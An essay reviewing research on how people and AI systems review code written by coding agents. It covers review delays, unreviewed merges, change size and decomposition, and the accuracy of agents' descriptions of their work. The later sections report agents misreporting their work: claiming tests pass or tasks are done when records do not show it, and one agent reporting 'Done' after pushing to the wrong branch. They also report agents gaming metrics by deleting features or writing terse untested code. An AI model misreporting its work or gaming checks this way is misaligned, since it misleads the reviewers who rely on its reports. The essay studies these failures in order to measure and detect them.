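Review times can rise sharply even when the changes submitted are no harder to review. In the simplest queueing model, changes arrive at random and take random lengths of time to review. If a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day and receives 8, the average time from submission to verdict is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If 9 arrive each day, the average doubles to 1/(10 − 9), or a full day.

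The active review figure should be closer to real effort, but it probably includes time spent waiting for authors to respond. If reviewers had worked 58.5% longer on each pull request while the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, total review work would have more than doubled. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms' review labor rose by 43.4%, or about 6% per pull request. This is only a rough check, because the two estimates may use different definitions, but it suggests that most of the added time is waiting.

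Their interviews with engineers suggest other causes of delay. One junior engineer, quoted in Pipeline Mag, worked on a project where the only approver was a senior colleague who looked at changes about once a week. A one-line fix could wait as long as a large feature. Another engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated commits had caused outages, and that the company then required senior approval for all AI-generated code. Such a rule would raise approval times at a firm that adopted agents, and the design would correctly count the increase as an effect of adoption, even if each change was as easy to judge as before.

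The study's closest measure of missed defects is the number of bug reports, which stayed flat. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching the extra defects. Suppose that before adoption 20 of every 100 changes were defective and reviewers caught 60% of those, missing 8. With 36% more changes and the same share defective, reviewers would have to catch about 71% of the defective changes to keep the number missed at 8. If the defective share also rose to 25%, they would have to catch about 76%.

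That would be a large improvement in review, but bug reports are a poor count of missed defects, because some faults take months to appear and some of the extra code may never reach users. As Woodruff notes, the study has no data on production incidents, and firms that pay for engineering analytics are presumably more disciplined than most.

### More code per reviewer at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines of code per human-landed diff rose 105.9% in a year. ("Landing" is Meta's word for merging.) The number of diffs per developer per month rose 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. Together, the two increases imply roughly three times as much code per developer each month.

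Reviewers' time did not grow to match the amount of code. Reading three times as much code at the same speed takes three times as long, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites guidance that reviewers should read no more than 200 lines an hour. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

AI reviewers are one possible remedy. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data had adopted them, but that people still did most of the reviewing.

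### Longer conversations about agents' code

Logs that identify the author of each change allow a more direct comparison of agents with people. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects for *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. Each conversation is a thread of comments attached to lines of a diff. People started 116,874 of the conversations about code written by people and 6,519 about code written by agents. AI reviewers started the other 155,397.

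Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments. Those about agent-written code were 11.8% longer, or about one extra comment per five conversations. Some of the extra discussion has little to do with the code. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to, then said it could not create pull requests.

There was a larger difference in how often the conversations led to code changes. Of the conversations about human-written code, 47.6% led to a related change without further exchange between people and AI, compared with 17.5% for agent-written code. The lower figure doesn't mean that agents ignore most comments, because about two thirds of the conversations about their code continued past the first round of human review, and some of those led to changes later. Zhong and colleagues also count a change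 only if it ends up in the merged code, so every conversation in a pull request that a project closes without merging counts as having led to no change, even if the agent did everything the reviewer asked.

Requests for clarification also made up a smaller share of reviewers' opening comments on agent-written code (17%) than on human-written code (31%). Perhaps agents explain their changes better, or reviewers see little point in asking an agent why it did something. The study covers only comments attached to lines of code, so it leaves out general discussion of a pull request and changes that reviewers approved without comment.

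### Comparing one agent with another

Differences between agents are harder to interpret because developers give them different work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examines 37,623 pull requests opened by five agents and by people from December 2024 to July 2025. Current agents are much more capable, but comparing them poses the same problems.

| Author | Median lines changed | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
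|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 59% | 10.5% |
| People | 52 | 76% | 11.5% |

Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, against 1 to 4 hours for the other agents. They were also five to eight times as large as the other agents' pull requests. Kraishan considers size a plausible reason for the wait and names it as the main confounder. Developers may have given Claude Code bigger tasks, or it may have written more code for the same task. The task isn't held constant in these logs, as it can be in an experiment on change size.

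Copilot's pull requests were reviewed the most, with an average of 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 change requests each. Copilot is built into GitHub, so more of the work on its changes may be recorded there. The dataset has review records for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's. Since 83% of Codex's pull requests merged, at least 77% of all its pull requests must have merged with no review in the dataset.

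Yet Codex had the lowest revert rate. Its users may have given it easy tasks, or read the diff inside Codex before opening a pull request. Kraishan also only estimated the revert rate, by looking for later commits that touched the most-changed file and had messages describing a revert. This method misses faulty code that someone rewrote without describing the change as a revert, and it may count reverts of other changes to the same file.

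### Why reviewers put changes off

The survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* helps explain the delays in these logs. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners how they handle AI-written pull requests, and 77.8% reported that more pull requests have needed review since AI-written ones became common. Many respondents decide whether a change is worth reviewing before they read it closely; 66.5% want its tests to pass first, and 56.9% want a clear description.

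Their most common reasons for postponing or skipping an AI-written change were:

- a vague or generic description (64.9%)
- a very large change with no clear division into parts (51.0%)
- missing tests for a change in behavior (51.0%)
- unfamiliar code with no context or rationale (46.4%)

A long wait for a first review can therefore be a symptom of poor reviewability. But 13.4% of respondents routinely review AI-written changes last, so they would delay even a clear one, and both kinds of delay look the same in the log.

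Change requests have a similar problem, because an agent could receive more of them than a person would for the same diff. If a refactoring (a reorganization of code that should leave its behavior unchanged) had passed its tests, 52.3% of respondents were likely to accept it from a person without further explanation, but only 19.7% were likely to accept it from an AI. Rahman and colleagues caution that the AI question always came second and asked specifically about *human* explanation, so the difference is an upper bound on the effect of authorship.

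### Changes that no person reviewed

Averages of review time or comments leave out changes that nobody reviewed. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. That sample is small, but Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) gives a similar impression from 77,949 merged pull requests by people and agents. In repositories run by teams, one in three merged without anyone's approval. Of the approvals, 62% contained no words, though some of those reviewers may have read the change carefully. Another finding was that 509 approvals came faster than anyone could have read the diff. Reviewsaur sells a tool meant to make reviewers read more carefully, so it has an interest in these findings.

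Unreviewed changes are unlikely to be typical, and Meta's records show how much this can matter. Its system RADAR merges some changes without human review after automated checks, which include an AI reviewer and a model that predicts the risk of each diff. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them. They also report that the diffs it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

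RADAR handles changes that were safer to begin with, so these ratios don't show that it reviews better than people. In the paper's example of the risk model, flagging the riskiest 10% of diffs captures 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% contain the remaining 40%, so their incident rate is 0.4/0.9, or 44% of the average, whoever reviews them. RADAR is usually stricter than this, admitting only the safest 5% to 50% of diffs depending on their source, and it also excludes sensitive code. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not randomized. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a duration can't fall by more than 100%.

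Removing easy changes also distorts the statistics for the rest. A team that makes 60 changes of 20 lines and 40 changes of 200 lines averages 92 lines per change. If an automatic system takes over 50 of the small ones, the average among those left for people rises to 164, although nobody has written a longer change. Some of Meta's 105.9% growth in lines per human-landed diff could have arisen this way, if that figure excludes the diffs RADAR landed.

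### When review gets faster

Even a perfect record of reading time would leave a basic ambiguity. Suppose a team logs exactly how long its reviewers spend on 200 agent-written changes in each of two quarters. The average falls from 30 minutes to 20, and the number of changes sent back falls from 40 to 26. The agent may have started to produce better and clearer changes, or the reviewers may have started to skim. These invented figures fit both explanations:

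| | First quarter | Second quarter, if changes are clearer | Second quarter, if reviewers skim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reading time | 30 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| Changes sent back | 40 | 26 | 26 |
| Defective changes | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Defective and sent back | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Defective and accepted | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Defective share of accepted work | 10.0% | 2.3% | 13.8% |

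The team sees only the first two rows, which are the same in both versions of the second quarter. Missed defects fall from 16 to 4 in one version and rise to 24 in the other. Woodruff makes the same point about dashboards, on which a team that reviews faster looks the same as one that has lowered its standards.

The size of the changes is the easiest measurement to add. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer can read about 67 lines in 20 minutes, so an average change of 150 lines would be a reason to suspect skimming, though not proof, because a reviewer can safely read a mechanical renaming much faster than new logic.

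The team could also trace later faults back to the changes that introduced them. This takes months, and the usual shortcut of counting reverts is incomplete. Microsoft's .NET team, for example, counts merged pull requests with "revert" in the title and warns that this may miss some reverts.

Reviewing accepted work a second time gives a quicker answer. If other reviewers took as long as they needed to check a random 50 of the 174 accepted changes, and found every defect, they would find about one on average if the changes had become clearer and about seven if the first reviewers had skimmed. Planting errors would measure the catch rate directly. Out of 20 planted errors as hard to spot as the agent's own, reviewers would catch about 16 if the changes had become clearer and about 8 if they were skimming.

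## Measuring the size and decomposition of a change

In an experiment, unlike in project logs, every agent can get the same task. An evaluator can then measure how much each agent changed, how much of that change the task needed, and whether the change is divided into parts that a reviewer can check one at a time. A program can do most of this counting. These measurements don't show whether smaller or better divided changes lead reviewers to catch more faults, and the evidence on that is stronger for AI reviewers than for people.

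### Five measures of size

Size has at least five common measures:

- lines changed, the added lines plus the deleted lines (an edited line counts twice)
- files touched
- kinds of file mixed, such as source code, tests, documentation and configuration
- lines outside the task's scope, meaning edits that nobody asked for and the task did not need
- size relative to a reference solution, usually the change that the project's own developers made for the same task

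An invented example shows how these measures give different results. An online shop wants to make shipping free for orders of €50 or more, and otherwise charge €12 for express delivery and €5 for standard. The human solution has 8 lines of source code and 12 lines of tests. Agent A writes the same source code, 30 lines of tests and 2 lines of documentation. Agent B puts the whole calculation in a single expression and writes no tests. Agent C writes the same 8 lines of source code as the human and no tests, and uses 8 more lines to change how another file rounds tax.

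| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Files touched | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Kinds of file | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Lines outside the task's scope | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Size relative to the human solution | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The same ratio, source code only | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Agent A's change is the largest by lines, files and file types, but everything in it serves the request, and it comes with the most evidence. Agent C's change is smaller than the human solution, but half of it alters tax calculations that nobody mentioned.

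Agent B has the best numbers in every row. Here is its calculation next to the human one:

```python
# Human solution
if total >= 50:
    return 0
if express:
    return 12
return 5

# Agent B
return (total < 50) * (5 + 7 * express)
```

Both return the same fees because `True` equals 1 in Python, as in the Django example. But a reviewer has to do arithmetic to find the €12 in agent B's version, and has no tests to help. An agent rewarded for short diffs can score well by writing dense code and leaving out tests. Reporting the sizes of source code and tests separately helps, as does comparing sizes only among changes that pass the hidden tests. Neither step penalizes dense code, so someone still has to look at a sample of the smallest changes.

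### How much of a change the task needed

Real agents' changes look like agent A's more often than one might expect. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the project's developers, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files.

The agents' new tests caught 68.1% of the 1,962 small bugs that researchers injected into the finished code, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. A penalty on total lines would discourage agents from writing these useful tests.

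To find edits that a task did not need, Goel and colleagues start from a patch that passes the tests and proceed as follows:

1. Split the patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines.
2. Undo one block and leave the others in place.
3. Rerun the task's tests.
4. If they still pass, count the block as unneeded.

Agent C's patch has three blocks: the new function, the line that calls it, and the tax edit. Undoing the function or the call makes the tests fail, but undoing the tax edit does not, so two of the three blocks are needed. The method needs no reference solution, so it is more flexible than the limits on files and lines in FrontierCode's rubrics.

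On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% for developers. The agents' small advantage depends on the tests, because a block that handles a rare input looks unneeded if no test supplies that input. When Goel and colleagues added AI-written checks of untested behavior, the agents' lead of 2.3 percentage points became a deficit of 4.5. But the developers' patches determined which behavior the checks counted as important, which favors the developers. The safest conclusion is that agents and developers left similar amounts of unneeded code on these tasks.

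A reviewer can't just skip the unneeded blocks, because 89% of the ones the researchers probed changed what the program does. Block size is also little help in finding them. The researchers tested how well different signals predicted that a block lay outside every function the developers had edited. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the undo-and-rerun method scored 0.718 and block size scored 0.478.

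Results were worse on longer tasks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks in five programming languages, most of the extra edits were code rather than tests, and models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (the rank correlation between success and the share of the change that was needed was −0.59).

### Edits to work that was already correct

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested whether agents leave a correct change alone. The study used 30 small pull requests to ten open-source projects. Wynter planted defects in 25 of them and left five correct. Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times, with instructions to review it against the project's conventions, fix any problems it introduced, and keep the change minimal. These are the results for the five correct pull requests:

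| Model | Left the code alone | Edited the code needlessly | Deleted the feature | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 25 runs | 16 (64%) | 0 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 25 (100%) | 0 | 8.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 20 (80%) | 5 (20%) | 21.6 |

The two larger models always edited correct changes, even though the instructions asked for minimal edits. The instructions also hinted that there were problems to fix, and the agents had no tools to compile the code or run tests. The set had only five correct pull requests, so the percentages could be quite different on another set. When an external checker reported nothing to fix, the agents made no code edits, but their only job in that condition was to fix what it reported.

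On the 25 defective pull requests, the agents often removed a defect by deleting a file that the pull request had added. Claude Fable 5.1 did this in 44 of 125 runs without the checker. Deleting the file also shortens the diff, so the change would look better on both a defect count and a size target, even though the feature is gone. The model's success rate was 80% if success only requires removing the defect, and 45% if the code must also compile and keep its feature. Wynter is affiliated with the company that makes the checker, which is a reason for caution about the checker's benefits, but less so about what the agents did without it.

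### Detection of bugs in larger changes

The largest study of size and bug detection used AI reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 review tasks. Each is a past pull request that contained a bug people later confirmed and fixed. A thousand tasks come from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company.

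Half of the open-source tasks use bugs that human reviewers pointed out before the change was merged. The researchers began with 1.4 million review threads, removed those with unsuitable comments, such as bot comments, and sampled 8,639 of the rest. An AI model then picked out 865 that described real bugs.

The other half use bugs that people reported after the merge. For each bug, the researchers found the earlier pull request that had last changed the lines altered by the eventual fix. That pull request may only have moved the faulty code, so they used an AI model to screen out pull requests that had not introduced the bug. They kept 500 tasks from each source. They also checked a random 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable.

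The AI reviewer receives the project as it stood, the diff, the title and the description, but isn't told that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three AI judges vote on whether any of them matches the known bug. The main score is recall within five comments, the share of tasks in which at least one of the first five findings matches the bug.

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they caught afterwards, an average of 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, averaged 47.7%. Results on the private repositories were up to 25.5% lower. Newer models will probably score higher, so the differences in score between kinds of change are more informative than the scores themselves.

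Yang and colleagues estimated these differences with a logistic regression, a model in which each feature of a change multiplies the odds of detection by a fixed ratio when the other features stay constant. Odds are the probability of detection divided by the probability of a miss, so a bug with a 71.9% chance of detection has odds of 0.719/0.281, or 2.56. Multiplying by the ratio for diff size, 0.591, lowers the odds to 1.51, which is a probability of 1.51/2.51, or 60.2%. The table shows this calculation for three features, starting from the best model's recall and from 56.2%, the detection rate across six leading models.

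| Feature | Odds ratio | Starting from 71.9% | Starting from 56.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed, one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale | 0.591 | 60.2% | 43.1% |
| One more kind of file in the change | 0.795 | 67.0% | 50.5% |
| Bug visible in the diff itself | 2.621 | 87.0% | 77.1% |

The model uses the logarithm of the number of lines, so a standard deviation in the first row multiplies the size of a change by some factor rather than adding a fixed number of lines. If that factor were four (an invented figure), a bug with a 71.9% chance of detection in a change of the median size, 189 lines, would have a 60.2% chance in a change of 756 lines. Each doubling in size would then multiply the odds of detection by the square root of 0.591, or about 0.77.

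Detection was also less likely in pull requests that fixed bugs (0.521) and more likely for severe bugs (1.906). Project size made no significant difference.

These are associations in past changes, and two things could exaggerate the effect of size. Large changes may contain subtler bugs in ways the regression doesn't capture. They may also contain several real bugs, of which the benchmark counts only one, so a reviewer who finds only the others gets no credit. CRBugBench also contains no changes known to be sound, so it can't measure over-rejection.

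### Evidence on human reviewers

Evidence about human reviewers is more limited, but it agrees with the direction of the CRBugBench result. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on long, complex ones. Yang and colleagues cite research at Microsoft in which larger changes received a lower proportion of useful comments. These findings don't show that size impairs human reviewers as much as it impairs AI reviewers.

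CRBugBench can't settle this. People caught 50% of its bugs, but only because the benchmark takes equal numbers of bugs from before and after the merge. It is more useful for comparing the kinds of bug that people and AI reviewers catch. People were relatively better at noticing maintainability problems and relatively worse at noticing severe bugs and reliability problems. If changes keep getting larger at companies such as Meta, it will become more valuable to measure directly how size affects human catch rates.

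### What makes a good part

A large task doesn't have to arrive as one large review. An agent can deliver it as a series of commits within a pull request, or as a stack, a series of pull requests in which each builds on the one before. For this to help a reviewer, each part should meet three conditions:

- It serves one purpose.
- With only this part and the earlier ones in place, the program builds and passes its tests.
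- A reader who has seen only the earlier parts can understand it.

Smaller parts are not always better. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, give an example of two edits that belong together. A program keeps a dictionary of storage backends and picks one by name when it starts. In simplified form:

```python
BACKENDS = {"local": open_store}
DEFAULT_BACKEND = "local"
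backend = BACKENDS[DEFAULT_BACKEND]
```

One edit replaces `"local"` in the dictionary with `"sqlite"`, and the other makes the same replacement in the default. If either edit is applied without the other, the program looks up a name that isn't in the dictionary and crashes. A third edit in the same patch changes how much the program logs and can safely form its own part. To prevent such breakage, the Linux kernel project requires the kernel to build and run properly after every patch in a series.

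### Scoring a decomposition

Lin, Zhou and Li (2026), in *AtomicCommitBench*, and Jiang and colleagues each developed automatic checks. Combined with one check by a human reader, they give a usable procedure:

1. Apply the parts in order. Each must apply without conflict, and the final code must match the original change exactly.
2. Build the program and run its tests after every part. Record the share of intermediate versions that build, and the share of tests that pass at one point and fail after a later part.
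3. Compare the grouping with one made by the project's developers, or preferably with several, since reasonable people split the same change differently.
4. Starting from the finished code, undo one part at a time and note which tests fail. If each part does a separate job, a given test should fail for only one of them.
5. Ask a reader to go through the parts in order, write down the purpose of each, and note every time a later part was needed to understand an earlier one.
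6. Report the number of parts and their sizes next to the other results.

The last step guards against the trivial solution of delivering the whole change as one part, which passes the first two checks if the change is sound.

For the comparison with developers, Lin and colleagues use the adjusted Rand index. It counts the pairs of blocks that share a part in both groupings and corrects for chance. A score of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 is what chance would give on average. Suppose a change consists of the shipping function, the call to it, its test and the tax edit. The developer puts the first three in one part and the tax edit in another. An agent puts all the source code in one part and the test in another. Of the six possible pairs of blocks, three share a part in the developer's grouping and three in the agent's, but only one pair, the function and the call, does so in both.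 Chance would give 3 × 3/6 = 1.5 shared pairs and a perfect match would give 3, so the index is

(1 − 1.5) / (3 − 1.5) = −0.33

The agent's grouping is worse than chance because it separates the new function from its test and mixes it with an unrelated edit.

### How agents divide their work

Agents often don't split up their work when nobody asks them to. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of agents' pull requests combined several tasks, and that excessive size was among the three most common reasons for rejection. In *Agentic Refactoring* (2025), 36.6% of agents' refactorings were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring, so a reviewer reading the messages would not expect them. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that the largest structural difference between agents' and people's pull requests was that agents used fewer commits. People's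 pull requests in that sample also changed more lines and files, which may explain some of the difference.

Some developers split the work themselves before the agent starts. One practitioner quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) said, "I generally create PR-sized chunks that I can review."

Agents can also split a change after finishing it. Lin and colleagues took 800 real series of two to eight commits, each series written by one developer, merged every series into one diff, and asked agents to split it again. Nearly all the resulting parts applied in order, so that check barely distinguished the methods. Agreement with the developers' grouping, measured by the adjusted Rand index, varied much more. The best setup, which used GPT-5.4, scored 0.46, compared with 0.34 for a rule that makes one part per file. The agents tended to group unrelated edits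 because they were in the same file, and to attach tests to the nearest edit instead of the edit they tested.

The agents did better on the undo check. On the 151 series where it was possible, 91.7% of the test failures for GPT-5.4's grouping occurred under exactly one part, almost the same as for the developers' grouping (92.2%). GPT-5.4's splits may therefore be about as practical as the developers' even where they differ. Lin and colleagues also found that artificial mixtures of unrelated commits were much easier to separate than real series, so a benchmark built from such mixtures would overstate how well agents split real changes.

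Jiang and colleagues split 131 large patches, written by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, into series of smaller parts and tested whether the program still ran after each part was applied. They counted a version as running if the testing tool could find and load the tests, which is a lenient standard because the tests didn't have to pass. With four existing methods, between 20.6% and 37.4% of the series included at least one version that did not run, depending on the method. Their own method tries the parts in order, has an agent revise the plan when a version fails, and merges neighboring parts if the revisions don't help. Every version it produced ran, with a median of eight parts per patch.

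The researchers then gave the split versions to other agents tasked with repairing patches that had broken existing tests. The share of successful repairs rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for another. Part of this gain probably came from a hint. Because every version ran, the researchers could use the failing tests to find the part that had probably introduced the fault, and they told the repairing agent which part it was. Splits from two existing methods, which came without this hint, raised success by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. Among four further models, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse.

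### An experiment with human reviewers

Only a few experiments have tested whether splitting a change helps people review it. Di Biase and colleagues asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review changes to a small Java game. The changes combined a new feature with a refactoring, came to about 100 lines in seven files, and included three defects planted by the researchers. Half the reviewers received the feature and the refactoring in one pull request, and the other half received them separately.

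| | One combined pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False reports of defects | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 0.66 |
| Median time to find a second defect | 3.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 0.17 |

Only the fall in false reports was statistically significant, and the researchers did not adjust for running several tests. In screen recordings, reviewers of the separate pull requests more often opened related files to check how the code was used, which may explain the fall. A false report can lead a team to send back sound work, so the result is evidence about over-rejection.

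Reviewers caught 48% of the defects in the combined version and 40% in the split one, so the experiment did not show that splitting raises the catch rate. With 14 people in each group, a rough 95% interval for the effect of splitting is from 26 percentage points lower to 12 higher. A change of 100 lines is short enough for a reviewer to keep in mind as a whole, so splitting may matter more for the much larger changes that agents sometimes produce.

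An earlier study by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both discuss, had more encouraging results. Students answered questions about a change more accurately, and in about the same time, when they saw it split into groups of related edits. Understanding a change better should help a reviewer judge it, but the two experiments together don't show whether splitting a change affects how many defects reviewers miss.

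### Decomposition as help with repair

The strongest result for decomposition comes from an older experiment on a different task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, asked 30 programmers to repair programs that GPT-4 had written for programming contests. An AI system first rewrote each program as smaller functions and described each one's purpose. An automatic check compared outputs to make sure the rewriting had not changed the program's behavior.

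Non-experts fully repaired 30.0% of the original programs and 63.3% of the decomposed ones, while experts fully repaired 56.7% and 90%. With the decomposed programs, non-experts also worked about 3.3 times as fast, and experts 2.4 times as fast. Decomposition helped most on hard problems and made little difference on easy ones.

Participants were poor judges of which decomposition would help. When they compared two versions without attempting a repair, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, given a few examples of real repairs, picked it 78.1% of the time. This is a reason to doubt ratings of how easy a change looks, including the star ratings that Ram and colleagues collected. Decomposition should instead be scored by how well people can work with the parts.

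The result does not carry over directly to review. The researchers had removed all programs that passed the tests, so every participant was debugging a faulty program. A reviewer doesn't know whether there is a fault. Wen and colleagues also note that they did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook. Finally, their method splits a program into functions, which can make the code longer, whereas splitting a change into commits doesn't change the final code.

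### Faults in how the parts interact

A reviewer who approves a change one part at a time may miss a fault that exists only when the parts are combined. Suppose the shop's first pull request changes all order totals from euros to cents, and the second adds the test `total >= 50` for free shipping. The conversion is correct, and the shipping rule looks correct to anyone who assumes that totals are in euros. Once both are merged, every order of 50 cents or more ships free. A single diff would at least show the reviewer both edits.

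As a rough estimate from the CRBugBench ratios, a bug with a 71.9% chance of detection when it is visible in the diff would have a 49.4% chance if it were not. If splitting a change moved half of an interaction out of view, the part under review would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations smaller than the whole to make up for it, or about 13 times smaller on the invented fourfold scale used earlier. This estimate treats associations from one set of AI reviewers as effects of splitting, and a reviewer can always reopen the earlier parts. But it suggests that splitting a change can make faults contained in one part easier to detect and faults that span two parts harder to detect.

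The conditions for a good part reduce the danger. Edits that depend on each other, like the two backend edits, belong in the same part, and tests run after every part will expose some of the remaining conflicts. A test that sent a real order through the checkout would reveal the free shipping, but a test that called the fee function with a total of 50 would not. A team can also have someone read the combined diff once at the end, checking only what the parts share, such as units, formats and names. The time this takes should count toward the measured review time of the split version.

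An experiment could measure the trade-off by planting some defects within a single part and others across two parts, then reporting the catch rate for each kind. Di Biase and colleagues reported only a combined total for their three defects, so a gain on one kind could have cancelled out a loss on the other.

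## Judging the explanation that comes with an output

An evaluator can ask four separate questions about the description, summary or other explanation that an agent hands over with a change:

- Is it true of the change?
- Does it mention what the agent left undone?
- Can someone other than the agent check its claims?
- Does it help the reviewer reach the right decision?

A description may be accurate in every sentence but leave out the fact that half the task is missing. Even an accurate and complete description may lead the reviewer to skip the code. Agents' explanations are often inaccurate or incomplete, and experiments with people give little reason to assume that an explanation improves decisions.

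### Comparing claims with the change

For the first question, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, developed annotation rules that work for most kinds of output. The first three steps below follow them:

1. Break the explanation into single claims that could be true or false.
2. For each claim, find the lines of the diff or the entries in the agent's log that would make it true.
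3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted, or overstated if it goes further than the evidence. If the records can't settle it, leave it out of the score.
4. Work in the other direction too, and list every change of behavior that the explanation doesn't mention.

The last step comes from a checklist in *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a benchmark for detecting commit messages that do not match their code.

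Suppose the agent that changed the online shop's shipping fees wrote: "Orders of €50 or more now ship free, on every checkout page. New tests cover the €50 limit. All tests pass." An evaluator might find the following:

| Claim | What the diff or log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of €50 or more ship free | The fee function returns 0 when the total is at least 50 | Supported |
| The rule applies on every checkout page | The phone app still uses its own fee calculation | Contradicted |
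| New tests cover the €50 limit | The tests use totals of 49 and 60 | Contradicted |
| All tests pass | The last test run came before the last edit | Overstated |
| (none) | Another file now rounds tax differently | Not mentioned |

Only one of the four claims holds up. The claim about passing tests may still be true, but the agent's records don't establish it.

Yang and colleagues applied their rules to 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37%), and 100 of those contained more than one. The accuracy figures for their automatic detector imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims it was tested on, or one in five, were unfaithful.

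Agents more often overstate their work than fabricate it completely. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong, 69% overstated what the work achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done." It had pushed to a branch the pull request didn't track, so the requested change never reached the pull request.

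Resolving such a claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, though the median was 5.6 minutes. These times exclude users' reading and testing between messages, so they understate how long users spent.

A program can do much of the comparison. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. With instructions based on their categories of error, the same model found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. One person labelled the reports and another verified the labels, so these scores measure agreement with one team's reading of the rules.

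### Mismatches in pull request descriptions

Research on pull requests gives a much lower rate. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a high degree of mismatch in 1.7%. Their automatic score does not compare claims with code, however. It combines three simpler checks:

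- whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed (weight 0.3)
- whether the types of file it mentions appear in the diff (0.4)
- whether its wording fits the type of task (0.3)

The false claim about every checkout page would probably pass all three. On 600 descriptions that the researchers labelled by hand, the score detected only 55% of the clear mismatches, so the 1.7% is closer to the share of mismatches that are visible without understanding the code.

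Measures of textual similarity have the same weakness. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* reports an average semantic similarity between description and diff of 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, and presents this as a sign that agents' descriptions generally fit their code. But a false description of a change uses much the same vocabulary as a true one. When Gong and colleagues used a similarity model to detect mismatches, only 8% of the mismatches it flagged were real.

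They also manually sorted 432 descriptions with partial or clear mismatches. Of these, 45% described changes that were not in the diff, 22% left out significant changes, and 19% were placeholder or generic text.

Projects merged 28% of the pull requests with a high mismatch and 80% of the others, but much of this gap comes from one agent. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects merged only 3.4% of those. Many of the mismatched pull requests may have been abandoned drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% and 82%. An association remained after the researchers controlled for agent, task type and size. This might be because reviewers notice misleading descriptions and reject them, but an agent that describes a change badly may also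 have written it badly.

### What the agent left undone

A true description can still mislead by omission. If the agent in the shop example deleted its claim about every checkout page, the description would become more accurate, but the reviewer still wouldn't learn that the phone app charges the old fee. To measure disclosure, an evaluator needs an independent record of what is missing.

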